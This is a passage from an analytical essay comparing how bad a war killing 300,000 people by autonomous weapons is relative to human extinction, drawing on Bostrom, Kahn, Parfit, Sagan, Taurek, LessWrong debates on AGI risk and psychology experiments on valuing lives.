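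Bostrom himself used a more careful scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, ranging from one person to a region or group, the whole world, and later generations. Severity is how badly it affects each of them. A harm can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, and crushing harms include death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. (Elsewhere in this comparison, severity means how bad an outcome is overall, which depends on both scope and severity in Bostrom's sense.) An existential risk is crushing and affects all, or almost all, future generations.

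In his examples for the grid, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and crushing.

The war with 300,000 deaths would go in the same cell as genocide, or in the neighbouring global cell if the fighting spread widely enough, and neither cell is moderate. Someone could call the war "moderate" only by averaging its crushing effect on each victim with the limited number of victims. The main advantage of Bostrom's grid for this debate is that it keeps the two separate. Those who stress extinction are talking about scope, while those who object to "moderate" are usually talking about what happens to each person.

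The grid does not show how much worse one cell is than another. Bostrom's remark elsewhere that history's worst disasters were "mere ripples" depends on a further judgment about which viewpoint to take.

### Kahn's "tragic but distinguishable" wars

Herman Kahn had this argument with his critics about nuclear weapons more than sixty years ago. He was a physicist turned military strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. Many people then assumed that an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone, or at least end civilization. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) wrote that a RAND study had made him seriously doubt this. He agreed that such a war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but he called it a limited catastrophe.

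In his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he set out what he meant in a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states". It paired the number of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover.

| Dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

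The number of dead roughly doubles from each of Kahn's rows to the next. The first row is already almost seven times the toll of the war with autonomous weapons. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row leaves roughly one American in nine alive.

Kahn wanted the table to affect decisions. Shelters and evacuation could cut the deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million, but a government that regarded both outcomes simply as the end of the world would never build the shelters. He also thought that leaders might have to decide whether to fight at all. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) lists genetic damage, postwar medical problems and the length of the recovery among the risks they might weigh.

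The mathematician James Newman reviewed the book for *Scientific American* in 1961 and wondered whether Kahn really existed or the book was a hoax in bad taste. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine a reply about thinking the unthinkable, but the editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned it down, saying that thinking about the thinkable would be more profitable. Kahn then defended himself in his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He argued that a doctor has to think about horrible diseases, and that refusing to look at a danger does not make it go away. He was tempted to ask critics who complained of his icy rationality whether they would prefer "a warm, human error".

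Kahn was surely right on the narrow point that a war killing 2 million people differs from one killing 160 million, and anyone who had to choose would want to know which was which. Newman's better objection was that a government seeing a row in such a table for 20 million dead and ten years of rebuilding may begin to think of that as a loss it could accept. Kahn's own book gave this objection some support. He reported that Americans he had asked thought it acceptable to lose between 10 and 60 million American lives to stand by their European allies, with most answers towards the top of the range.

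The recovery times were also much less certain than the column of numbers suggests, because no modern economy had ever lost a tenth of its people in a day. Two decades later, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was warier of Kahn's adjective. *The Effects of Nuclear War* puts "limited" in quotation marks and warns that even a limited attack could kill Americans on a scale without precedent. It describes a large-scale exchange as a calamity unprecedented in human history.

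For all that, Kahn's heading avoids the fault in "moderate harm". Every row is tragic, including the mildest. He could rank the wars, and say that one was eighty times deadlier than another, without telling anybody that 2 million deaths were a middling sort of thing. (His "limited" is closer to the line, since it invites the same misunderstanding as "localized" did in the LessWrong thread.)

His numbers were also more informative than labels would have been. On the five equal logarithmic bands, the first six rows of his table would all be "significant", so a planner who had only the labels could not tell 2 million deaths from 80 million.

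### Experiments on lives as a share of a total

Kahn noticed that people seemed to reach the figure of 60 million by taking a third of the country's population, a proportion that felt comfortably less than half. If the country had been twice as large, the same method would have made 120 million deaths acceptable. Psychologists later tested whether people judge lives by proportion.

The best-known experiments, reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996), began from a finding about the senses. A candle is conspicuous in a dark room and barely noticeable in a bright one, because the difference people perceive depends on how much light there is already. The researchers suspected that people respond to lives in the same way, valuing a given number less when more are at stake, and called this effect psychophysical numbing.

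In one study, 54 undergraduates imagined that they were officials of a small developing country choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a domestic programme for roads or jobs, rather than with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6, with positive numbers favouring the refugees. The small camp scored 0.45 on average and the large one −0.20, although most of the students understood that both programmes would save the same number of lives.

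When asked directly at the end, 44 percent of students said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent chose the larger camp. Only one student mentioned riots, which could be a sensible reason to favour the smaller camp because scarce water might start one in a crowded place. Seven mentioned contagion, which could be another because patients in a crowded camp might catch the disease again, but several of them used it as a reason to help the larger camp.

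A second experiment, with 162 students at the University of Oregon, found a larger difference. This time the aid was a plane carrying equipment that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. It would meet an additional 45 percent of a small camp's need for clean water, and an additional 2 percent of a large camp's. On a scale of benefit from 0 to 8, students rated the plane 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent of the time. These results exclude the 17 percent of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in the small camp.

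The third experiment used death tolls close to the one in the running example. Another 165 students acted as the head of a charity and decided how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. They did this for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About two thirds of the students demanded more lives when the disease killed more people. In that group, the median demand was 9,000 lives for the disease with the lowest toll, which amounts to paying at most about $1,100 a life, and 100,000 lives for the one with the highest, or $100 a life. Another 28 percent asked for the same number each time, and their median was 100 lives, or $100,000 a life.

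When the same students saw the three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, most ranked the treatments by that number. Only 16 percent ranked them by the proportion of victims saved. So the effect is weaker when the comparison is easy to make.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) later tried to replicate the two refugee experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?*. The comparison of refugee camps with roads and jobs failed to replicate three times, and the results went the other way, with people valuing the same number of lives more in the larger camp. FORRT's record of replications, in its entry on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, lists the overall outcome as mixed. The original study was small and its result now looks unreliable, so it would be rash to say that people always value lives less when the total is larger.

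Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe a study by Summers and others of how people perceive death tolls, rather than how they value rescuing people. The perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large. (The paper's text gives three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) If the rule held up to human extinction, which nobody has tested, extinction would seem about 26 times as large as the war with 300,000 deaths, instead of 27,000 times. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which would make extinction seem about 25,000 times as large, almost a thousand times the ratio under the first wording.

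Both sides of the debate can use these findings. Critics of "moderate" can say that 300,000 deaths look small only because they are being compared with 8.2 billion, as 4,500 refugees may look few in a camp of 250,000. But numbing also makes the gap between a terrible war and extinction seem smaller. People who worry about extinction have long complained that others react to the death of everyone as if it were just one more disaster, and an exponent of 0.32 is what they would expect.

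Language may make matters worse. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues point out that writers have described the bombing of Hiroshima, which killed about 140,000 people, as "havoc" and a "disaster", words that people also use for far smaller events. English has no ordinary word that would fit an event twice as deadly but be too strong for Hiroshima.

The researchers themselves held that "a life is a life", so in most circumstances the value of saving a given number of people should not depend on how many others are in danger. This principle does not depend on the experiments. If it is right, preventing the war is worth the same whether or not the world also faces extinction, and the headcount ratio of 27,000 is no reason to discount any of the 300,000 deaths. It also implies that preventing extinction would be worth enormously more than preventing the war.

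However, proportion can matter in another way. If the 300,000 dead were nearly all the speakers of one language, rather than people scattered across a large country, the language and much of what people had made in it would be lost too. A count of deaths would not include that loss.

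## What extinction adds to the deaths of everyone alive

Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, about 27,000 times as many as a war in which autonomous weapons kill 300,000. This ratio includes only deaths.

Suppose that instead of going extinct, humanity suffered one such war every year for 27,000 years. The wars would kill roughly as many people as extinction would. But about 360,000 people are born each day, and if births continued at anything like that rate, one war a year would not shrink the population, and humanity would still exist at the end. Someone who thinks extinction would be worse than this series of wars must believe that extinction takes away something besides the lives of the people it kills.

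### Lives that would never begin

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

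With today's population, the war with survivors would kill about 8.1 billion people and the war without survivors would kill 82 million more, so by number of deaths the first gap is 99 times the second. Parfit still judged the second gap greater, because humanity could have a very long future if some people survived. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is a few thousand years old. If all of that possible history took a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

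Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness in them, would object to the loss of all the happiness that later people would have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Nobody can say how many deaths are as bad as the loss of all future mathematics, so we can't use this second view to calculate how many times worse extinction would be. But it supports his answer without requiring anyone to count people who have not been born.

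Both groups' arguments depend on the survivors rebuilding. Let *q* be the chance that they do, and suppose that the future matters so much more than the immediate deaths that the deaths hardly affect the comparison. The war with survivors then destroys, on average, a share 1 − *q* of the future, and killing the last 1 percent destroys the remaining share *q*. The second loss is greater only if *q* is above one half. If *q* is 90 percent, the second loss is nine times the first. If *q* is 30 percent, the war with survivors causes most of the expected loss, and Parfit's answer would be wrong on his own values.

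In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1983), the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people would never be born if humanity went extinct. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war could darken and cool the whole planet, and he thought this made extinction possible. Some people had replied that the death of everyone would be only about ten times as bad as the several hundred million deaths that planners already expected. Sagan thought this comparison left out most of the loss because it didn't count future generations.

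Sagan assumed that the population would stay the same size, that people would live about 100 years on average, and that humanity would last another ten million years, which is roughly how long a successful species lasts. That is 100,000 lifetimes, so a population of about 5 billion gives 500 trillion people still to come. He concluded that the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for "the more modest nuclear wars that kill 'only ...".

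Sagan used the phrase "more modest" for wars a thousand times deadlier than the one in the running example. He was making a comparison, and he put "only" in quotation marks, so he can hardly have meant that such wars were mild. But if extinction counts as the loss of 500 trillion lives, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and lets the rest recover causes only 0.0016 percent of that loss. That is less than half the share that 300,000 deaths make up of the 8.2 billion people alive. If the war with autonomous weapons is a moderate harm because it is such a small fraction of extinction, then so is the death of 8.1 billion people, provided that the survivors have enough descendants. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that, which is a good reason not to infer that a harm is moderate because it is a tiny fraction of extinction.

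Bostrom's estimates are larger still. In his 2013 paper, he assumed that the Earth could support at least a billion people for another billion years. At 100 years a life, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he estimated at least 10⁵⁸ lives, assuming that humanity's descendants settle much of the reachable universe and live as minds running on computers.

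These are estimates of how many people there could be, and the number to expect may be far lower. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant *r*, humanity will last 1/*r* years on average. At 1 percent a year, that is a century. On Sagan's other assumptions, and with today's population of 8.2 billion, another 8.2 billion people would live during that century, so extinction would prevent 8.2 billion future lives in addition to causing 8.2 billion deaths. For humanity to last ten million years on average, the yearly risk would have to be one in ten million. So someone who thinks extinction is quite likely this century can use Sagan's figure only if they also believe the risk will fall very steeply afterwards.

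| What extinction costs | Lives | Ratio to 300,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | about 27,000 |
| The same, plus future people if a 1 percent yearly risk never falls | 16.4 billion | about 55,000 |
| Future people, Sagan | 500 trillion | about 1.7 billion |
| Future people, Bostrom (2013) | 10¹⁶ | about 33 billion |
| Future people, Bostrom (2014) | 10⁵⁸ | about 3 × 10⁵² |

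In every row that includes future people, a life that never begins counts as much as a death. Many people reject this moral assumption. A couple who decide against a third child have not done anything comparable to killing a child. Let *w* be the weight of a life that never begins, with a death counting as 1. Extinction is then as bad as 8.2 billion + *wF* deaths, where *F* is the number of future people. If *w* is one thousandth and *F* is Sagan's 500 trillion, extinction is about 1.7 million times as bad as the war. Even if *w* is only 1/61,000, future people matter as much in total as everyone alive. So a person can give a life that never begins very little weight compared with a death, as long as that weight is above zero, and still agree with Parfit about his two gaps.

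The weight could also be negative. Anyone who expects most future lives to be miserable would count their absence as a gain, so a larger *F* would make extinction look better. In a later essay, Parfit admitted that this bleak view had been fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but he thought future people would be able to prevent most human suffering.

### Whether anyone loses by not existing

That essay, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017), was unfinished when Parfit died. It begins with a case in which humanity goes extinct without anyone dying early. People discover a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, and everyone chooses it.

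On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The ending of Parfit's story is not bad on this view, because the people in it got what they wanted and the children they did not have never existed to be deprived. Parfit called principles of this kind "deeply mistaken", given what people could achieve in the next million or billion years, but he granted that they were not obviously mistaken. It is natural to doubt that something can be bad if it is bad for no one.

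Parfit's argument against them starts with two women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. Refusing the treatment would plainly be worse for her child. Clare is not pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait. Yet if she doesn't, she has not made things worse for anyone, because the child who dies at forty has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

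The non-identity problem also arises on a large scale. Suppose a country chooses cheap energy that leads to floods and heat waves centuries later. The policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive is a different person from those who would have lived under a safer policy. The people who drown in the floods would never have existed under that safer policy. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for somebody, the country has done nothing to regret, a conclusion Parfit found impossible to believe.

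The argument seriously weakens the strict principle. It gives less support to Sagan's total, because Clare will have one child either way. Someone can believe that it is better for happier people to exist in place of less happy ones and still see no reason to add people. Extinction is the extreme case of a difference in how many people exist. Parfit called cases with different numbers of people the hardest, and he said that one may doubt whether the existence of more people would in itself be better.

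Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes the opposing side in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She argues that people who will never exist cannot object to a principle, so their absence cannot make extinction wrong. The loss of civilization or intelligent life could make it wrong only through its effects on people who do exist. She concludes that causing extinction is wrong because of the harm to the living, including pain, early death and the distress of knowing what is coming. On her view, it would not be wrong for everyone to freely stop having children if nobody suffered from it.

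Finneron-Burns asks which acts are wrong, whereas Parfit compares how bad three outcomes would be, so one can agree with both. (Scanlon's theory also weighs complaints one person at a time, so it is doubtful that 8.2 billion deaths add up to a single larger complaint.) But suppose her list of harms also covers everything that is bad about extinction. The headcount ratio of 27,000 then needs little adjustment, because an extinction in which machines kill everybody involves all the harms on her list for 8.2 billion people. Denying that future people count therefore helps critics of the word "moderate" less than they may hope, because the ratio drops from the billions to the tens of thousands and the war still looks tiny beside extinction.

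Johann Frick thinks extinction would be a further loss, but he doesn't measure it in lives. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) he contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that people should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he prefers, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. Many people similarly want tigers to exist in a thousand years, for reasons that a calculation of the tigers' enjoyment would not fully capture.

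If Frick is right, Parfit's second gap includes a loss that the first does not, because 82 million survivors are enough to keep humanity in existence. It is unclear how great that loss is. It isn't calculated from the number of future people, so doubling the length of the future would not obviously double it, and the larger figures in the table above are no longer relevant. The same idea also makes a war that wipes out a people or its language worse, if these too have value for their own sake.

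In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler considers what the end of humanity would mean to people still alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second version, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler conjectures that many people would lose heart. Someone looking for a cure for cancer, which might take decades, would have little reason to carry on, and even work with quicker results might seem pointless. He also observes that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. People who love music, for example, want others to keep playing it after they die.

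A person-affecting view can accept this reason for thinking extinction worse, because the despair belongs to people who exist. But it applies only if they know extinction is coming. If a disaster killed everyone in an hour without warning, nobody would have time to find their work pointless. In a slow extinction the loss could be enormous, since despair might spoil what remained of 8.2 billion lives. Wars can cause similar despair on a smaller scale, among people who expect their town and everyone in it to be gone within the year, though they can usually hope that someone will remember them.

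### The 2025 dispute over "8 billion"

In 2025 several LessWrong users argued about whether it matters in practice that extinction counts for far more than 8 billion deaths. One had assumed it did not, because if extinction from AI is reasonably likely, 8 billion deaths already outweigh all the lives AI might save through better medicine. An argument for slowing down should then not need to mention future generations.

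Another user replied that this was far from obvious. Nearly everyone alive today will die within a century anyway. If only those people matter, the best way to help them may be to abolish ageing, and the user thought the most promising way to do that was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. If a safer route to AGI took more than fifty years, most people alive now would die before it arrived. The user argued that somebody who cared only about people alive now should therefore prefer to rush if rushing was less than 50 percent likely to kill everyone.

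Let *R* be the number of years that the average living person has left, and suppose a gamble has a one-half chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise adds *L* years to each life. The gamble gives each person ½(*R* + *L*) years of life on average, which is more than *R* whenever *L* is greater than *R*. The user put this threshold at about 35 years, which was probably too low. The supporting figures came from a table made with ChatGPT, in which 4 billion of the people alive today are dead by 2055. About 62 million people now die each year. At that rate, fewer than 2 billion would die over thirty years, and even an ageing population would not double that. People therefore have more years left than the table implies, and the gamble would have to offer more years to be worth taking on this measure. A gamble that offered a life of a thousand years would still meet the higher threshold.

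The user described the gamble to show what follows from ignoring future people, not to endorse it, and gave a second example for the same purpose. According to the user, people who hold this position argue that AI development should slow down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. The figure presumably comes from the death rate. A little under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if AGI would prevent those deaths, a year's delay would mean that nearly 1 percent of the people alive die. The user objected that anyone who followed the rule consistently would probably bring about extinction within a hundred years. The arithmetic is right, because at a risk of 1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance falls below one half after 69 years.

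A third user answered that nobody would have to take the gamble a hundred times, because the benefit of AGI, if it comes, comes once. If building it now is 8 percentage points riskier than building it in ten years, the rule favours building it now, and the world runs that additional risk once. If it is 30 points riskier, the rule favours waiting. This seems the better reading, because the rule limits the additional risk to accept for each year by which AGI arrives sooner, and does not commit anyone to run a 1 percent risk in every year of the century. The objection would succeed only if other technologies repeatedly presented the same trade-off, and the third user did not expect many of them to.

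This user also thought that the practical difference was smaller than it looked. Even using the 1 percent figure, and without counting future people, it would probably make sense to delay the most powerful systems for about ten years and spend heavily on safety. The user saw about a 7 percent chance that the world would do as much as that figure justified. The first respondent largely agreed that a person who ignored the future should still oppose the present rush, though less forcefully. Someone else questioned the premise about medicine. AI companies were spending around $200 billion a year on research and longevity researchers less than $10 billion, so anyone who wanted longer lives could move the money, with almost no risk of extinction. The reply was that humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

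The phrase "8 billion" is also ambiguous. Suppose someone sets events in motion in 2025 that kill everyone in 2035. One user listed three ways to count the victims. The narrowest includes only people alive in both years, about 7.6 billion. A second includes everyone alive in 2035, about 8.9 billion, many of them children born after 2025. A third adds all the descendants those people would have had. The user expected the narrowest count to be the least popular, and it is hard to see why a nine-year-old's death should count for less because the child was born after the events began.

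Compared with 300,000 deaths, the first two answers give ratios of about 25,000 and 30,000, so the choice between them hardly matters. Only the third can raise the ratio to millions or billions. A person-affecting view allows the second answer, because those children will exist whether or not the disaster happens. This form of the view is better than one that includes only people who are alive now, which oddly implies that a plan to kill schoolchildren is harmless if it is made before the children are born.

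### No second chance

A participant in the 2023 thread about Pfeifer's post had a different reason for treating extinction separately. The survivors of a world-shaking disaster can try again and will want to do better, the participant argued, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. The participant therefore regarded extinction as a natural threat level to consider by itself, not just as the last point on a scale. Sagan had said something similar about nuclear war, whose long-term effects scientists cannot test by experiment, "at least not more than once".

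People can make many kinds of disaster less likely by studying earlier ones. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. Governments agreed in 1925 to ban the use of poison gas in war, after seeing what it did in the First World War. A war in which autonomous weapons killed 300,000 people might likewise persuade some of the governments that now block a treaty to support one. Preventing human extinction requires a different method, because people have no earlier case to study and must get their precautions right beforehand. This difference matters even to someone who cares only about the 8.2 billion people now alive.

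The lack of a second chance makes extinction harder to prevent, but that doesn't in itself make extinction worse. A lesson has value because it protects somebody later on. After extinction there is nobody to protect, so on a person-affecting view the missing lesson adds no harm beyond the 8.2 billion deaths. If a disaster kills half of humanity, the other half can learn from it, but that outcome is better than extinction chiefly because 4.1 billion more people are alive, which the death count already reflects. The lack of a second chance is an additional loss only if it matters whether there are people in the future, or if humanity has value for its own sake. The argument then depends on the same premises as Parfit's or Frick's, so adding it to theirs would be double counting.

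Some catastrophes that people survive would also leave no second chance, so the boundary is slightly wider than the participant put it. People who could never rebuild after a disaster, or who lived under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, might understand what had gone wrong and still be unable to correct it. The argument therefore applies to existential catastrophe, of which extinction is one kind.

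The lessons learned from the war don't make it a lesser harm, because only the survivors get a second chance. If the war led to a treaty that saved 300,000 other people, the net number of deaths would be zero, but the people who died in the war would not benefit from the treaty.

### Experiments on whether extinction is uniquely bad

Parfit guessed at what most people would say about his three outcomes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports what people said when asked. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad. The main experiments tested whether people thought it uniquely bad, meaning that the difference in badness between near-extinction and extinction is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction.

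The researchers changed Parfit's wording a little. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and the war with an unspecified catastrophe. The smaller catastrophe killed 80 percent of people instead of 99, which made recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Only those who ranked "no catastrophe" first and extinction last were then asked which gap was greater.

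In the first of these experiments, researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions. In the basic version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking. As Parfit had guessed, most of those 213 did not judge extinction uniquely bad; only 50, or 23 percent, did. The other versions tested possible explanations. One replaced the world's people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe left 80 or 100 percent of people sterile but killed nobody. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity might recover from the smaller catastrophe. The last said that humanity would reach a future without war, crime or sadness unless it went extinct.

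The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They ran only the basic and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. For each group, the table shows the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
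|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

All four changes raised the percentage in both countries, although the effect of sterilisation among the Americans could have been chance (*p* = 0.059). Schubert and colleagues conclude that in the basic version people think mainly of the victims. The smaller catastrophe kills four fifths as many people, so the last fifth does not seem to add much. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, people feel less for the individuals and think more about the end of the species.

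That explanation fits the dispute over autonomous weapons fairly well. Someone who focuses on the people who die will see a war that kills 300,000 people as an enormous harm, and for the same reason will see nothing special in the deaths of the last 20 percent of humanity. Someone who focuses on the species may reverse both judgments. The experiments do not show which of them is right. A participant who counted only deaths would correctly say that the first gap was four times the second.

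The jump from the basic version to the utopian one is less informative because the two versions differed in more than the quality of the future. The utopian version also stated that humanity would return to its original size after the smaller catastrophe, while the basic version left recovery open. Participants who doubted that a fifth of humanity could rebuild had good reason to call the first gap greater, even if they cared a great deal about the future. Some of the increase may therefore come from the promise of recovery rather than the happiness of future people. The reminder has a similar weakness, since participants were told what to consider just before they gave their answers.

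The Oxford percentages also leave out many of the students, because only those who gave the expected ranking reached the question about the gaps. In the basic version, that was 65 of 99. The researchers suggest that members of the group devoted to existential risk may have been motivated to work against extinction by a belief that it is uniquely bad. It is equally possible that people who join such a group then read Parfit and adopt his answer.

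Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, in which the questions have tempting wrong answers, were somewhat more likely to call extinction uniquely bad. The researchers take this as a hint that more people would agree with Parfit if they thought harder, but high scorers may differ from others in other ways that explain the result.

The team ran the American and Oxford replications itself, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test of the three outcomes. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up, but it shares an author with the earlier paper and used different questions. In it, 69 percent of one American sample (185 people), 66 percent of another (251 people) and 70 percent of a Chinese sample (143 people) said that extinction within a hundred years would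 be bad. Most of the rest in each sample called it neither good nor bad.

Americans most strongly endorsed a mixture of the reasons the philosophers give, including the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people care only about suffering, but it is compatible with a person-affecting view, since a painless death still takes away the rest of a life.

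In another of their experiments, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent. Some participants had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was 9.5 percent. Considering the smaller disaster first seems to have made extinction look worse to them, or at least more deserving of priority. If only the number of deaths mattered, the required probability should be about 8,200 times lower for the whole world than for the city.

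## Whether such harms can be put on one scale

The figure of 8,200 assumes that 8.2 billion deaths are exactly 8,200 times as bad as a million deaths. Saying how many times worse one outcome is than another requires a unit of badness. People can also compare harms less precisely, by saying only which is worse or by sorting them into categories such as "moderate" and "extreme", which requires boundaries between the categories.

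We can rank two harms even when we can't say how many times worse one is, or whether either is moderate. A geologist who scratches quartz with a diamond learns that diamond is harder, but not how many times harder, or whether quartz counts as a hard mineral. It is just as easy to rank extinction as worse than the war, but that ranking doesn't show that extinction is 27,000 times as bad, or that the war is a moderate harm. Some philosophers doubt that the harms of different people's deaths can be added together at all.

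### Whether deaths add up

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagined having a drug that six people would die without. One of them, David, needed all of it, and the other five needed a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked who they would be worse for, since David would lose as much by dying as any of the five, and nobody would lose five lives. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

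Taurek contrasted this with a fire in which someone can rescue either five valuable objects from one room or a single object from another. The rescuer will take the five because together they are worth more to him. Taurek did not value people in that way. He cared about a man losing an arm because the man would miss it, whereas a statue would not miss its arm. Many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine, and in his view separate deaths do not add up to a larger loss either.

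If he is right, the 300,000 deaths can't be added together, so nobody can call them a tiny fraction of a larger total. This may appeal to people who dislike the word "moderate", but it also means that 300,000 deaths are no worse than the death of one other person. People who object to "moderate" usually do so because the toll is enormous, and that objection also depends on adding up deaths.

Even so, Taurek could have agreed that extinction is worse than the war. His argument was about separate groups, and in a footnote he set aside cases in which the groups overlap. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that Taurek should accept the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If each living person scores 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, extinction gives everyone 0, while the war gives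 300,000 people 0 and everyone else 1. The war is therefore better than extinction for nearly 8.2 billion people and worse for nobody. This ranks the two outcomes without adding different people's losses together.

A problem arises when the two harms kill different people. Suppose a plague would kill everyone except the 300,000 people whom the war would kill. The plague is better for those 300,000 and the war is better for everyone else, so by Taurek's reasoning neither is worse. Now suppose the war kills another million people. This larger war is worse than the smaller one, yet it too is neither better nor worse than the plague. Using similar cases involving fewer people, Muñoz shows that Taurek must give up transitivity, the rule that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

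Muñoz doesn't think this makes the view nonsense, because the value of an outcome might have a separate dimension for each person instead of a single total. He finds it stranger that no number of lives can make one outcome better than the other. He suggests a milder version in which one outcome is better if it saves more people by a certain margin. The plague would then be far worse than the war, but two wars that killed 300,000 and 301,000 different people might be too close to rank.

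Taurek also argued that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the five, and that another person who had the drug could therefore choose to save David too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may put himself first because his own life is at stake, whereas a bystander who loses nothing either way does not have that reason. If such permissions extended to bystanders, a bystander could save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, because the first stranger would be allowed to put his own arm first. Taurek accepted this conclusion, but few other people would.

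Parfit pointed out that a person who has fifty headaches suffers more than a person who has one. If fifty people have one similar headache each, he argued, they suffer about as much in total as that one person, though nobody feels the total. C. S. Lewis had claimed that a million fellow-sufferers add no more pain, since no one suffers the sum. Parfit asked why Lewis did not also require that someone feel the whole sum at a single moment. In Parfit's view, suffering at other times adds to the total, and so does the suffering of other people. He also wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," and denied that saving the larger group shows unequal concern.

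This is enough to rank any two death tolls, but not quite enough to give a ratio, because each additional death could make things worse by a different amount. Parfit thought that comparisons of suffering were rough even in principle. Deaths look easier to compare than headaches, but they also differ. Suppose the people killed in the war would have lived another 50 years on average, while the average person alive today has 42 years left. Extinction would then take away about 23,000 times as many years of life as the war, though it would kill 27,000 times as many people. Giving a ratio therefore requires choosing whether to count lives or years.

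Taurek let numbers count in one kind of case. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south. The captain of the only coastguard ship must choose where to go first. If the islanders paid for the ship together, they might have agreed in advance to send it to the larger group, because nobody knew where they would be and this policy gave each of them the best chance of rescue. But people who lived permanently in the south would have reason to refuse. Public spending on disasters raises a similar problem. Everyone has a reason to want extinction prevented, but people whom an army is likely to hunt with drones have an additional reason to want money spent on preventing that war.

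### Headaches, paraplegia and death

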